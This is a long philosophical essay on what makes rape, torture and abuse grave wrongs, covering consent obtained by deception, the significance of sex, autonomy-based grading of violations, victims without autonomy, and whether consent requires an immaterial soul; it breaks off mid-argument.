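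The philosopher Tom Dougherty argues in *No Way Around Consent* (2013) that Rubenfeld's account of rape still depends on consent. Some people enjoy being tied up during sex. They give up physical control of their bodies, but this isn't rape, because they agreed to it. Rubenfeld accepts this. But if agreement makes the difference, Dougherty argues, then lies used to get that agreement matter again. Suppose Jones sleeps with Smith only because he falsely told her he went to Yale. On Rubenfeld's view this isn't rape, but it seems to become rape if she then asks Smith to tie her up and he does.

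Rubenfeld answers that requiring both force and a lack of consent is not contradictory, though he hasn't decided which lies would invalidate consent to being tied up. His view is consistent, but he concedes that force alone doesn't make the act wrong, since tying someone up is criminal only if they haven't agreed to it. Rubenfeld also counts abusing an unconscious person as force. But the man in Gardner and Shute's undiscovered case has no resistance to overcome, so "force" here seems to mean little more than taking control of someone's body without permission, and the explanation still depends largely on a person's authority over their own body.

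Dougherty also describes two real impostors. One posed as a doctor and told women that they had a fatal disease. He said the cure was sex with a man who had been injected with a special serum, and he was that man. The other telephoned women, pretended to be their partners and persuaded them to wait for him in bed, blindfolded, with the door unlocked. Neither took physical control of his victims, so on Rubenfeld's view neither committed rape, though Rubenfeld would let the law punish them for something else.

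Dougherty finds it intolerable to treat these men lightly, and he can't see a principled line between their lies and Smith's. He reluctantly concludes that it is a serious sexual wrong to get someone into bed with any lie if they would otherwise have refused. He would rather not call it rape, and he doesn't object to hair dye that made no difference or to keeping quiet about one's past. Jubb (2017) writes in *Consent and Deception* that most people probably take what Dougherty calls the "lenient view", that lying about one's job or romantic intentions to get sex is sleazy but only a minor wrong.

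Deborah Tuerkheimer, another of Rubenfeld's critics, defends something like the lenient view by arguing that deceived people still consent, because nobody ever consents with perfect information. Rubenfeld replies that, by this reasoning, the investors Bernie Madoff cheated consented to his taking their money.

Two acts can both lack valid consent without being equally grave. In law, a con man and an armed robber both take money without consent, but most people think the robber does something much worse, even if the sums are the same. The women deceived by the man on the telephone had agreed to sex with their partners, not with him, whereas Jones did choose Smith, though for a bad reason. The man on the telephone therefore overrode his victims' authority over who may touch them far more completely than Smith overrode hers. We can condemn him without treating every seducer's boast as a serious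 crime.

This answer weakens the third step of Rubenfeld's argument, because sex by deception needn't be as grave as rape even if it always violates sexual autonomy. The answer also makes his riddle part of the wider problem, since we still need to know what makes some violations of autonomy so much graver than others. Brennan-Marquez (2013) objects that Rubenfeld's own principle has perverse results, as the autonomy principle does, and that Rubenfeld gives no independent reason for preferring his.

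### The medical student and the tomato

Daniel Statman raised a similar difficulty for Gardner and Shute's view that rape is the sheer use of a person. In his example, which Watt reports in *The Story of Rape*, a medical student sneaks into an unconscious woman's room and studies the structure of her face to revise for an exam. He uses her body for his own purposes without her permission, which is creepy but not remotely as bad as rape. Watt adds a dental student who puts on gloves and examines a sleeping person's teeth. His dental school should probably expel him, but few people would want him imprisoned for life.

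These examples also count against saying that rape is so grave only because it violates the victim's authority, since both students do something that only the sleeping person could permit. Watt thinks the difference is the emotional importance of sex. In his view, people measure every sexual act against the ideal of making love, which rape negates. Many people may feel this way, but if rape is so bad because sex ought to be loving, it is hard to see how one can approve of casual sex.

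Benatar posed this choice in 2002. He argued that if sex is morally like eating, which he calls the casual view, then raping someone is no more serious than forcing them to eat a tomato. Jeffrie Murphy, a philosopher of law, had already compared rape with forced eating in 1994. He also imagined someone who believes society has made too much of sex and therefore thinks courts should judge a rape mainly by the victim's physical injuries.

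Benatar allows that someone who takes the casual view of sex can regard some rapes as especially serious. It is worse to force a pork sausage on a person who keeps kosher than on someone who eats pork every week, even if you think the dietary rule is a mistake. Similarly, rape may be worse for a victim who believes that sex belongs with love. But this explanation would make the gravity of rape depend on the victim's opinions about sex, which is a terrible result.

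Benatar thinks the opposing "significance view", which reserves sex for love, does explain why rape is so grave. On this view, a rapist forces on his victim an act that should express deep affection, and so shows extreme indifference to what is deepest in her. But the view also condemns casual sex. Benatar doubts that any position in between is stable, because he thinks any reason for regarding sex as important enough to make rape a special wrong is also a reason for restricting sex to people who love each other.

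Morgan doubts that even the significance view succeeds. A love letter should also express deep affection, but a bully who makes a classmate copy one out to a stranger has done nothing comparable to rape. Benatar, like people who reserve sex for marriage, would need to explain why indifference to love is so much worse when the act is sexual.

### Control over sex without reserving it for love

In *Promiscuity, Paedophilia, Rape, and the Significance of the Sexual*, Fiona Woollard replies to Benatar that people find his dilemma tempting partly because they picture rape as ordinary sex without consent. As Brison observed, nobody describes theft as gift-giving without consent. Two people aren't having a conversation if one is forcing the other to speak. Archard is willing to define rape as non-consensual sex and still regards it as a serious wrong, and Woollard agrees that it matters little whether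 rape is called "sex".

A more important mistake, according to Woollard, is to judge how serious a violation is by how much the victim values the activity. In Archard's example, borrowing a woman's car without asking is worse than borrowing her lawnmower if she values the car more. If rape worked the same way, it would be worse the more the victim valued sex. Murphy seems to reason like this when he suggests that raping a sex worker may be less serious because she treats her sexuality as something to sell. Archard objects that it would be just as wrong to rape a woman who has tried sex and given it up because she doesn't value it.

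Woollard explains why the car is a misleading comparison. The main thing its owner loses is the chance to drive it herself. A rape victim mainly loses control over whether this man does this to her, rather than a chance to have sex. Control can matter a great deal even to someone who has no use for the activity itself. For example, a person who would never want a tattoo has a strong interest in nobody tattooing her in her sleep. The important question is therefore how valuable control over sex is for a person, whether or not she realises its value.

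To explain why this control is so valuable, Woollard draws on Seiriol Morgan. Morgan thinks that sexual desire begins as an animal appetite, but that people can give it almost any meaning, including love, admiration and the wish to humiliate. Sex can therefore be physically overwhelming and also reveal a lot about how one person regards another. Woollard concludes that how people treat us sexually implies something important about their attitudes towards us as people with bodies.

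Sex need not be loving for control over it to matter. Painters need control over what they paint, but that doesn't mean they should paint only what they love. In Woollard's view, a sexual encounter between near strangers can be good if it is respectful and both of them want it wholeheartedly. Benatar is right that rape can't be especially grave if control over sex doesn't matter much, but he wrongly assumes that whatever makes control important must also determine whom one should sleep with.

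Woollard also thinks the tomato makes Benatar's comparison sound sillier than it is. Force-feeding usually means pushing food into the mouth of a person who is struggling, and it often leaves them bruised and bleeding. Like sex, food is a bodily need that people give meaning to, so her account may imply that force-feeding is as bad as rape. She is willing to accept that, because she wants to explain why rape is so grave, not to prove that nothing else is. But she suggests that the two may differ because people who eat together mostly enjoy the food, whereas people who have sex enjoy what they do to and with each other.

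Woollard doesn't claim to have a complete theory of why sex is important. Her account can apply even to someone to whom sex means very little, because other people's attitudes towards sex matter to them too. A man who thinks of sex as a way to degrade women can use it to degrade a woman who has never given sex much thought. By contrast, a student who looks at a sleeping woman's face probably has no particular attitude towards her.

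### What sexual contact conveys

Morgan's own theory also relies on the meaning of sexual contact. He calls an attack sexual if the attacker treats the victim as a tool for sexual gratification. An attack can fit this definition even if the attacker wants only to frighten or humiliate her, because some kinds of touching carry a sexual meaning whatever the motive.

Morgan thinks people generally understand sexual contact as something both parties do for the sexual pleasure of at least one of them. An attacker who forces it on someone therefore represents the victim as having joined in the attack, which Morgan calls a kind of victim-blaming within the act itself. People don't understand a punch as something the attacker and victim do together, so on this theory groping someone can be worse than punching them in the same place.

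Sussman makes a similar point about torture, but his is about how complicit the prisoner feels. In Morgan's theory, the suggestion of complicity comes from what sexual contact generally means, so it can apply even to an unconscious victim.

This helps explain why some people ask rape victims, but hardly ever mugging victims, whether they really wanted it. But falsely suggesting that someone took part seems far too small a wrong to account for the gravity of rape. A man who falsely boasts that he slept with a colleague who turned him down also represents her as willing, but he wrongs her far less than if he had raped her. Morgan can reply that the boaster hasn't touched her, and that the insult is much worse when it comes with a violation of her rights over her body. But then most of the gravity might come from what the attacker does to her body, and the theory still has to explain why adding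 this suggestion makes such a difference. It also has trouble distinguishing rape from a brief grope, since both would convey the same thing. Woollard's account does better here, because people have much more reason to want control over whether they have sex than over whether someone briefly gropes them.

### Three ways to grade a violation

One could grade violations of autonomy by how many options they take from the victim, or by how central the matter is to the victim as a person. One could also ask whether the wrongdoer seizes the victim's power to choose or only interferes with a particular choice.

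| Way of grading | Theft | Twenty years in prison | Rape | Torture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Options lost | Usually few | Most of those a person has | Varies; possibly none if nobody finds out | Varies; possibly few if it is brief |
| Centrality | Usually low | High | High, if control over sex matters to everyone | High for the body, but the torturer's demand may be trivial |
| Power of choice seized | No | Not directly | Often, if the victim is awake | Yes, or at least attempted |

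Judging a violation of autonomy by how many options it removes works well for many thefts. Someone who loses an umbrella can do nearly everything she could do before, while someone who loses her savings may have to give up her home. It also explains why an unwanted handshake hardly matters. But a long prison sentence removes far more options than an hour of torture, so by this measure the prison sentence should be a much graver violation. This problem is close to Pruss's puzzle about prison.

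A guilty prisoner may deserve his sentence, but a corrupt judge who knowingly sends an innocent man to prison for twenty years commits an appalling wrong, perhaps worse than a short episode of torture. Lost options therefore affect how grave a violation is, but they can't explain what is so bad about torture, or about an undiscovered rape, after which the victim can do everything she could have done anyway. If we graded violations by lost options, a burglar who takes a pensioner's savings would commit a far worse wrong than the rapist. The obvious remedy is to give more weight to the options that matter most, but that is grading by centrality.

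Judged by centrality, rape is among the gravest violations of autonomy, provided that Woollard is right about the value of control over sex. Centrality also explains why stealing a widow's wedding ring is worse than stealing a more expensive watch she never wears. Shafer and Frye's idea of a personal domain is a version of this approach.

However, people can interfere with something central to someone's life without doing anything as bad as torture. A cook who secretly puts pork in an observant Jew's dinner overrides him on a matter that may be more important to him than almost anything else. The diner has every right to be furious, but he is much better off than a prisoner under torture. Prison is also a problem for this approach, because it separates people from their children, work and homes without being as bad as torture. And a torturer may only want information that hardly matters to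 his victim. Miller's thief might have given up the stolen goods for a modest reward, but torturing him to find them would still be torture. The thief's body is central to him, but that doesn't explain why torturing him is worse than punching him, since a punch also interferes with his body.

The test of whether the wrongdoer seizes the victim's power of choice gives the most convincing result for torture. A man serving a long sentence can still decide what to believe, whom to write to and whether to appeal. A torturer tries to take over the ability to make such decisions. A pickpocket doesn't interfere with that ability, and a mugger does so only briefly.

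Yet taking away a person's power of choice isn't always so grave. Suppose a prankster slips a strong sleeping pill into a friend's drink, and the friend sleeps safely on the sofa for eight hours. The prankster has shut down his friend's power of choice more completely than many torturers do. That is nasty and dangerous, but it isn't comparable to torture. The gravity seems to come from using a person's own feelings and will against him, as Sussman argued, rather than just suspending them for a while.

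This approach also fits only some rapes. A rapist may frighten his victim so badly that she can't think, but he may instead ignore her refusal while she continues to think clearly. If she is unconscious, she isn't exercising any power of choice for him to seize. Rubenfeld's idea of self-possession fits these cases better, since a rapist can take control of someone's body without affecting her mind. But police officers who carry a protester off a road also have nearly complete control of her body for a minute or two. To explain why that is much less serious, Rubenfeld would have to appeal to what the officers are doing with her body, which raises the question again of why sex is different.

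So none of the three ways of grading gives the right result for all four cases. The best explanation of why torture is so grave seems to be that the torturer turns the victim's power of choice against him, and of why rape is, that the rapist takes control of something that everyone has a very strong claim to control. Both explanations apply when a rapist also sets out to break his victim's will, but neither can replace the other.

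Prison also differs from rape and torture in whether a criminal can lose his right against it. A man who commits a crime can lose his right to some of his money and to some years of his freedom. Hardly anyone thinks he can lose his right not to be raped by any crime, and most people say the same about torture as a punishment. The number of options he loses can't explain this, since he might well keep more of them if the court had him tortured and sent home than if it imprisoned him. Two protections that he keeps in prison do help explain it. He can still think his sentence unjust and refuse to say otherwise, and nobody gains a right to use his body for sex. A court that ordered torture would be trying to take away the first protection, and a court that ordered rape would certainly take away the second.

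## Victims who cannot direct their own lives

Most people would put abusing a baby among the worst things anyone can do. But if rape and torture are so grave because of what they do to people's choices and control, it is hard to see why abusing a baby should be as bad as torturing an adult. A torturer can't turn a baby's power of choice against her, because she doesn't have one yet. She has also never controlled who touches her, since other people lift, wash and dress her as they think best.

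A sleeping woman keeps her authority over her body, and a natural explanation is that she can reason and choose when she is awake. A baby can't do this yet, a man with advanced dementia no longer can, and some people with profound cognitive disabilities never will. Bauer and Svolba discuss the problem these people raise for anyone who thinks reason gives humans a special moral status. Some humans are no more rational than animals, so either they lack this status or reason isn't what confers it. Animals raise a further problem, because burning a dog's paw for fun is also a serious wrong.

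### A victim who may not understand consent

In 2017 Jeff McMahan and Peter Singer wrote a newspaper article about Anna Stubblefield, a philosophy professor convicted of sexually assaulting a man with severe cerebral palsy. She said he had consented and they loved each other. Much of the article questioned whether he was too impaired to consent. McMahan and Singer added that if he was, it was "less clear what the nature of the wrong might be", since he might not have the concept of consent and had apparently found the experience pleasant. *Moral Philosophy Doesn't Need a License to Cause Harm* (Cullison, 2017) reports that the article caused an outcry among philosophers. An appeal court reversed the conviction (*Ableism, ambiguity, and the Anna Stubblefield case*, 2017), and Stubblefield later pleaded guilty to a lesser offence.

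An essay in Public Discourse objects that McMahan and Singer's reasoning would also apply to a small child who didn't understand what an abuser was doing and didn't resist. McMahan and Singer drew no such conclusion and allowed that Stubblefield might have wronged the man. The objection is still a fair test, because if an act is wrong only when the victim refuses it, understands it or suffers from it, some child abuse would not be wrong.

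One reply is that abuse damages children later in life. In *What's wrong with sex between adults and children?*, the sociologist David Finkelhor (1979) argued that this was too weak a basis for the prohibition because it relied on evidence that was not yet firm. He thought it better to say that children can't give full and informed consent. In *Promiscuity, Paedophilia, Rape, and the Significance of the Sexual*, Woollard agrees that the wrong doesn't depend on later suffering. Someone might be devastated to discover that a man had abused her in childhood while she was unconscious, and her distress makes sense because he had already done something terrible to her.

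But a baby can't consent to a bath or a vaccination either. Her parents can agree to these for her, but they can't agree to abuse. Finkelhor's argument explains why a child's apparent willingness doesn't count as consent, but not why nobody else can give permission for her.

### The same nature at every age

Followers of Aquinas answer the problem about babies by saying that a baby already has the same kind of soul as an adult, and therefore the same rational nature, even though she can't use it yet. Lee (2017), in *Having a Rational Nature as the Basis for Being a Subject*, compares this with an eighteen-year-old who says she can run a marathon. She can't run one today, but she could after eight or ten weeks of training. Lee calls this a radical capacity, meaning one she has because of the kind of being she is. A baby has a radical capacity to reason, and so does an old man with dementia,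 though disease keeps him from using it.

His main argument is about where to draw the line.

1. People have basic rights either because of the kind of being they are or because of some ability they have developed, such as being able to think about their own future.
2. Abilities like this develop by degrees.
3. A mere difference of degree can't justify respecting one human being and using another as a thing.
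4. So people have basic rights because of the kind of being they are, and every living human being has them.

Lee supports this with the example of a man in a coma who will wake up without his memories or skills and have to relearn even how to walk and talk. Killing him would be wrong, and the reason can't be his earlier mental life, which is gone for good. The example is convincing, but the future he would lose explains the wrong at least as well as his nature does.

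McMahan (2005), in *Our Fellow Creatures*, rejects the idea that people can get their moral status from what is normal for their species. Suppose all human beings are born sinful and deserve hell, except for one woman whom God made without sin. It would be unjust to damn her just because sinfulness is normal for humans. Lee accepts that what is normal for a species isn't enough for moral status and that each individual must have the capacity to reason. He thinks even babies born without most of their brains have this capacity in a blocked form, because surgeons may one day be able to correct the defect.

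This stretches the idea of a capacity very far. Surgeons might also learn to give a chimpanzee the power to reason. Lee would presumably say that this would change the chimpanzee's nature but restore the baby's. However, he seems to need an idea of what is normal for each kind to tell restoring from changing.

People who don't believe in the soul can also appeal to rational nature. The Kantian philosopher Christine Korsgaard gives a similar answer in *Précis of fellow creatures* (2022). She describes an infant as a being at a certain stage of life, not a separate kind of being, and a person with dementia as someone who should be able to reason but can't. On her view, moral standing belongs to the subject of a whole life. George and Lee, in *The Nature and Basis of Human Dignity*, equate our rational nature with natural capacities for thought and free choice, that is, the natural capacity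 to shape our own lives. So they too think people matter because of something closely related to autonomy, but they think every human being has it.

Even if a baby has full moral status, this doesn't explain what makes abusing her so bad, because a doctor who vaccinates her is also dealing with someone of full moral status. Feser's explanation, that a torturer tries to subvert the victim's reason and will, doesn't fit a baby who isn't using either. Lee and Tollefsen's definition of torture covers burning her, but it is so broad that it also covers brawls.

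### Souls of another kind

If a soul is what makes a body alive, then dogs and even plants have souls too, as Aquinas believed. A plant's soul lets it feed, grow and reproduce. An animal's soul also lets it perceive and feel, and a human soul lets a person reason as well. Aquinas thought an animal's soul perishes with its body but a human soul does not. On this view, a baby and a dog both have souls, but only the baby's is rational.

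McMahan asks people who believe that only humans have souls how they can tell that animals don't. Aquinas's followers can reply that animals have souls but show no sign of abstract reasoning. A newborn baby shows no sign of it either, so these followers have to rely on what she will be able to do later, or on what other humans can do.

Aquinas thought people shouldn't be cruel to animals mainly because it might make them cruel to one another. Kant thought much the same. Levine, in *Korsgaard on animals and ethics*, quotes Kant as saying that a man who shoots his dog because it can no longer work "does not fail in his duty to the dog", but damages his own humanity.

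Korsgaard finds Kant's explanation incoherent. If a man can be cruel to a dog, then whatever makes cruelty to people wrong also makes cruelty to the dog wrong. The explanation also fails for a castaway who will never see another human being, because it would still be wrong for him to burn his dog to pass the time.

Aquinas's followers could improve on his explanation by using his own account of animal souls. If a dog's soul lets it feel pain and want things, then things can go well or badly for the dog itself, and a cruel owner wrongs it by making them go badly. But then the cruelty is wrong because the dog suffers, and someone who doesn't believe in souls can say that too.

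### Choices that a child will make later

Autonomy theorists can also appeal to what a baby will be able to do when she grows up. *Child’s Right to an Open Future* (2001) explains that Joel Feinberg distinguished two kinds of children's rights. Dependency rights are rights to things like food, shelter, care and protection. Rights-in-trust, which Feinberg called the child's right to an open future, are rights that adults look after until the child can use them herself. For example, someone who cripples a baby before she has learned to walk has already violated her right to walk as an adult.

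Parents can't permit the abuse of their child because they hold the child's rights in trust. A trustee who spends an orphan's inheritance on a friend betrays the orphan, even if he gave himself permission. The right to an open future also applies to the boy whose coach interfered with his chance to find out what he wanted.

A child's right to an open future is a poor guide to how bad an act is. A baby with an illness that will kill her before she is three has no adult choices to protect, yet a carer who abuses her does something just as terrible as if she were healthy. Parents who bring up their daughter in a remote religious community may close off far more careers to her than a cruel babysitter would, but they needn't have done anything anywhere near as bad.

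In *No right to an open future*, Millum argues that whatever is justified in claims about this right comes from the child's interests or her other rights. That seems correct for abuse. The dying baby has a right to care and protection now, whatever she would have chosen at twenty.

### Choices that someone made earlier

In *Autonomy and the Demented Self*, Ronald Dworkin (1986) thinks we should let people make decisions that are bad for them because autonomy lets them shape their lives according to their own values. The reason can't simply be that they know best, because we let people smoke even when they agree that they shouldn't. People with serious dementia can no longer shape their lives in this way, so Dworkin denies that they have a right to decide for themselves. But he thinks that decisions they made earlier about their care should still count, a principle he calls precedent autonomy.

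Dworkin's view of autonomy can have harsh results. *Interpreting and Improving Advanced Directives for Dementia Patients* (Bae, 2018) describes his later example of Margo, a woman with advanced dementia whom a medical student called one of the happiest people he had known. Dworkin asks us to imagine that she had once left instructions to receive only palliative care if she developed dementia. On his view, respecting her autonomy would mean withholding treatment that could prolong her life, though he accepts that there may be other reasons to treat someone in her position.

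Precedent autonomy explains less about abuse. Dworkin says it requires an actual decision about the person's present circumstances, and few people leave instructions telling their carers not to assault them. It also doesn't cover people who were never able to make such a decision. An autonomy theorist could answer that nobody has to forbid an assault in advance. If a woman had the right to refuse for eighty years, it would be odd if her carers could ignore that right once she forgot it. This answer assumes that she is still the same person. Dworkin believes she is, and anyone who thinks a person is a living body can easily agree.

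Past wishes can't be the whole explanation, though. Suppose a man of fifty signs a document allowing his future carers to hit him whenever he is a nuisance. Thirty years later, he has dementia and cowers when his carers come into the room. The document doesn't make it all right to hit him. Dworkin can explain why, because he thinks people with dementia keep a right to have others act in their best interests, but that right is separate from the right to autonomy.

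Jaworska (1999), in *Respecting the Margins of Agency*, thinks Dworkin underestimates what people with dementia can still do. She argues that they may still be able to value things, which doesn't require a view of their life as a whole. The Justice's *Who decides now?* (2025) explains that by valuing she means caring about something in a lasting and meaningful way. A woman who doesn't know what year it is may still care deeply about who sees her undressed. A carer who leaves her naked in a corridor overrides something she values now.

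Hirsch (2023) makes a similar case for young children and people in the middle stages of Alzheimer's disease. They may have what she calls "pre-forms" of autonomy, which express what matters to them and are more than passing desires. Late-stage patients don't meet her conditions, and newborn babies presumably don't either. These simpler kinds of agency can therefore help explain why it is wrong to abuse many people, but not why it is wrong to abuse someone who has none, such as a patient who no longer cares who undresses her.

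*Remaining True to Ourselves* quotes a claim that it is "nonsense" to think dignity, privacy and bodily integrity affect the well-being of many severely impaired patients. Even if this were true, it would only show that violating their privacy doesn't harm them. It could still wrong them, just as the man in Gardner and Shute's case of undiscovered rape gravely wronged his victim even though he may not have harmed her.

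### What people object to when they object to torture

In *Fellow Creatures*, Korsgaard (2004) defends animals by asking what autonomous people are trying to protect when they forbid torture. Her defence doesn't depend on showing that animals have some autonomy.

1. Rational beings can ask whether they should do what they feel inclined to do. When they decide to pursue something, they treat it as worth pursuing.
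2. Much of what they care about has little to do with reason. Like other animals, they enjoy eating and playing, and they dread pain, injury and loss of control.
3. By treating these concerns as important, they commit themselves to the view that it matters what happens to any creature that experiences and pursues its own good.
4. Other animals are creatures of this kind.
5. So people have duties to animals, not merely duties concerning them.

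Moral laws can protect animals even though animals can't help make them, just as a law against murder protects foreign visitors who can't vote. Korsgaard says that autonomy puts people "in a position to make the demand" that nobody torture them, but that it isn't the reason for the demand.

The third step is the most controversial. Someone might object that she values her own comfort only because she is a rational being, so her choices commit her to nothing about dogs. Korsgaard borrows a reply from the philosopher Allan Gibbard, who adapted it from R. M. Hare. If you were about to lose your power to reason, and could decide now whether someone would torture you afterwards, could you honestly say that it wouldn't matter?

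Nobody could, and this shows that torture is terrible partly for reasons that don't depend on rational agency. It less clearly shows that we have duties to dogs, because people may simply care about what happens to themselves. *Further Thoughts on Fellow Creatures* (Godfrey-Smith, 2021) rejects central parts of Korsgaard's argument but agrees that people should treat animals much better. A utilitarian would say more simply that pain is bad for whoever feels it. Autonomy plays a fairly small part in Korsgaard's explanation of why burning a dog is wrong. It makes people capable of having duties, but the duty not to burn the dog comes from the dog's pain.

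### Whether abusing a baby would be less bad

The most plausible answer combines several explanations. Babies, people with advanced dementia and dogs can all suffer, can't protect themselves, and often depend on their abuser. Spiecker and Steutel (2000), in *A Moral-Philosophical Perspective on Paedophilia and Incest*, argue that sex must not exploit anyone's vulnerability, and that this requirement is separate from consent. A parent who abuses a child also betrays the child's trust. A rapist or torturer may wrong a competent adult in a further way, by overruling her refusal or turning her own will against her.

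One of the wrongs is missing when the victim is a baby, which would make the abuse less bad if everything else were equal, but it rarely is. A baby can't run away, call for help or tell the police, as an adult may be able to. Nor can she comfort herself with thoughts, as a prisoner can by telling himself that his captors are criminals and that his friends are looking for him. Abuse may also affect how she learns to trust people, whereas an adult has usually learned this already. On the other hand, she can't spend the night dreading what will happen in the morning.

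Because a baby cannot choose, other people have less freedom in how they treat her than in how they treat an adult. An adult can agree to a tattoo or a boxing match, but nobody may tattoo a baby for fun or let someone punch her, whatever her parents think. The law has sometimes been slow to recognise that young children can't agree to sex either. According to *Children Sexualisation and the Law* (Fanghanel, 2021), French courts accepted only in 2005, in a case involving five-year-olds, that very young children could never consent to sex.

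Suppose, though, that a doctor sexually abuses a baby who is under anaesthetic. She doesn't suffer, the abuse has no later effect on her, and nobody ever finds out. The doctor exploits her helplessness, but so would Statman's medical student if he studied her face while she slept. A post at Practical Ethics considers the idea that apparent willingness is enough when someone will never be able to understand what sex means. It admits that this idea is problematic when applied to children and adults with permanent cognitive disabilities. The post would keep sex with them illegal because exploitation is so likely, but it allows that in some individual cases nobody may be wronged. This position is much too weak, because the doctor would still have gravely wronged the anaesthetised baby if she had a disability of this kind.

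A better explanation is that the baby already has authority over her body, which adults hold in trust for her and may use only for her good. The doctor violates this authority even if she doesn't notice. Feinberg's idea of a trust helps explain this, but the trust can't rest only on her future choices, because the abuse would be just as wrong if she were dying. Lee's view has a clear advantage here because he thinks she has full rights from the start. Korsgaard's view shares this advantage if moral standing belongs to a person's whole life rather than one stage of it.

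Grouping babies with animals would have unacceptable results. *A direct Kantian duty to animals* proposes that people should use broadly consequentialist reasoning to promote animals' welfare, but that such reasoning doesn't govern duties to rational agents in the same way. That might allow a vet to hurt one dog to spare several others worse pain. Hardly anyone would accept the same reasoning about babies. Korsgaard, in *Animal Selves and the Good*, suggests that good things may be better, and bad things worse, for creatures with more unified selves, without those creatures being more important. This may help explain why torturing a person seems worse than torturing a mouse. But a baby presumably has a less unified self than an adult, so the unity of her self shouldn't be the only thing that determines how badly an abuser wrongs her.

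### Three patients on a ward

A nurse, annoyed that three patients are crying, burns each of them on the hand. One is a forty-year-old man recovering from an operation, who can't get out of bed but can think clearly. Another is a six-month-old baby. The third is a woman with advanced dementia who no longer recognises her children. The burns hurt equally and heal completely.

| Account | The man | The baby | The woman with dementia |
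|---|---|---|---|
| Suffering | Freedom from pain, fear and bad memories | Freedom from pain and fear | Freedom from pain and fear |
| Authority over one's body | His right to refuse | A right that adults hold in trust for her | A right she had before and keeps |
| Feinberg | Not about adults | Her right to protection, and her open future if the burn affects it | Not about adults |
| Dworkin | His right to decide for himself | Not covered by past wishes | Her right to have others act in her best interests, and any relevant past decision |
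| Jaworska | What he values | Probably nothing yet | Whatever she still values |
| Lee | The rights of a being with a rational nature | The same | The same |
| Korsgaard | His choices and his good as a living creature | Her good as a living creature | Her good as a living creature |

Sussman's account adds little even in the man's case, because the nurse isn't trying to make him do anything. If the nurse had also burned a therapy dog, the accounts based on suffering and on a creature's own good would explain why that was wrong, but Lee's account of rights would not.

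Most people would think worse of the nurse if he had chosen the woman because she might forget the burn by morning. Yet if only suffering mattered, her forgetting might mean that he had wronged her least. Her poor memory makes her easier to abuse, but it doesn't weaken her claim to protection.

The man can tell the nurse to stop, and the nurse wrongs him further by ignoring the request. The other two burns are no less serious, since the nurse had no more right to inflict them and the baby and the woman had even less chance of getting help. Afterwards, the man may report the nurse, or he may accept an apology and forgive him. The baby's parents and the woman's children can also report the nurse, but they can't forgive him on behalf of the baby or the woman.

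## Whether agency and human worth need an immaterial soul

Lee thinks all three patients on the ward have full rights because each has a rational nature. He also thinks reason requires something immaterial. If he is right, people who explain the nurse's wrong by the patients' authority over their bodies may be relying on souls without realising it. That could be true even if no attacker can injure a soul, because a soul might still be what gives a woman a will for a rapist to override, or what makes her worth more than a machine.

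### Whether consent needs a soul

In the 2016 Public Discourse essay about the former Stanford student, Kevin Stuart argues that consent would mean nothing if people were only bodies.

1. According to materialists, matter is all there is, so a person is only a body and has no immaterial soul.
2. Without a soul, nothing in a person can choose freely. There are only physical events with physical causes.
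3. Consent has no moral significance without free will.
4. So if materialists are right, nobody really consents to anything. The rapist could not have done otherwise, and his victim had no real freedom to say yes or no.
5. But people of every outlook feel horror at rape, and Stuart thinks this shows that at some level they know better.
6. So a person must be more than a body.

Stuart grants that serious materialists find rape vile, but he thinks their theory can't account for their reaction. He also rejects the view that the soul merely owns its body, which he says reduces rape to trespass.

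The second step moves too quickly from materialism to determinism, the view that earlier causes settle everything that happens. Many physicists think some atomic-scale events happen by chance. Huemer has a better argument for this step. The behavior of a physical thing follows from the behavior of its particles and its surroundings. Each particle either can do only one thing or does one of several things at random, and nobody controls random events. So Huemer thinks free will requires a mind with powers that particles lack. He adds that arguing against free will is self-defeating, because reasoning is a kind of deliberation, and nobody can deliberate without assuming that they have alternatives.

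Compatibilists reply that people can have free will even if determinism is true. On a common version of their view, a person chooses freely if her choice responds to her reasons. Suppose a man asks a woman to come home with him. She thinks it over and says no, because she finds him dull and has to get up early. If he had been better company, she might have said yes. Her answer depends on her reasons, even if earlier events in her brain caused every step of her thinking. If he had drugged her, she might have nodded at anything he suggested, whatever reasons she had to refuse. A compatibilist can therefore explain why her refusal is a free choice and the nod would not be. Courts draw this distinction without asking whether anyone has a soul, by considering drugs, threats, lies and age.

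The English philosopher John Locke held a similar view in the seventeenth century. Wilson (2016) explains in *Managing Expectations* that Locke thought it made no sense to call a will free. For Locke, a person is free when nothing stops him from doing what he prefers, though Wilson thinks Locke also counted some obstacles inside the person. Locke's example is a drunkard who sees that drink is ruining his health and using up his money, but whose thirst drives him back to the tavern. His craving overrides his better judgement, which can happen whether or not he has a soul.

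Compatibilism faces a serious objection, though. Suppose the man could secretly alter the woman's brain so that she found him fascinating, thought the matter over calmly and said yes. She would be responding to her reasons, but her consent would be worthless. A compatibilist can say that the man has taken control of how she decides, which ordinary causes such as her upbringing don't do. Opponents will reply that in both cases something outside the woman settled her answer. Believing in souls doesn't solve this problem, because her consent would be just as worthless if the man altered the desires in her soul instead of her brain.

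Some philosophers agree with Stuart that determinism would rule out free will, but don't think freedom requires a soul. Peter van Inwagen, one of the best-known critics of compatibilism, believes that people are living organisms with no immaterial part. Robert Kane describes a businesswoman who sees an assault on her way to an important meeting and is torn between stopping to help and going on. Kane suggests that a conflict like this disturbs the brain so much that her choice isn't settled in advance, but that she acts for her own reasons whichever she chooses.

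Huemer would presumably say that her choice is then random. But the same problem arises for a soul. If its character and wishes don't settle what it will choose, its choice looks just as random as the businesswoman's. Huemer could answer that the soul itself settles what it chooses, but then a materialist could say that the woman does too, since she is a living animal who makes up her mind.

If nobody had free will in any sense, that would still be a problem for morality, because rapists and torturers might not deserve blame. But a patient who asked for an operation would still differ from one whom a surgeon cut open against her wishes. And the woman in the undiscovered case isn't choosing anything at the time, so her complaint can't depend on how free choices come about.

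Even if Stuart is right that nobody could choose without a soul, it doesn't follow that we need the soul to explain what is wrong with rape. Nobody can choose without oxygen either, but we don't need to mention oxygen to explain that a rapist wrongs a woman by ignoring her refusal.

In *Body and Soul*, Segal retells a parable from the ancient rabbis in which God asks a soul why it sinned. The soul blames the body, saying it has been as pure as a bird since it left the body. The body blames the soul, saying it has lain like a rock since the soul departed. God reunites them and judges them together. Similarly, a woman might need a soul in order to refuse, but she, rather than her soul, would be the one refusing.

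### Imagining oneself without a body

The philosopher Gerald Harrison (2016), in *A Moral Argument for Substance Dualism*, argues for an immaterial mind from people's worth instead of their freedom.

1. When a moral intuition is clear and most people share it, it is fairly good evidence of a moral truth.
2. It seems obvious that people have a worth that doesn't depend on how pleasant their experiences are. Harrison didn't deserve less respect after he stubbed his toe, and he doesn't lose his worth when he is unconscious.
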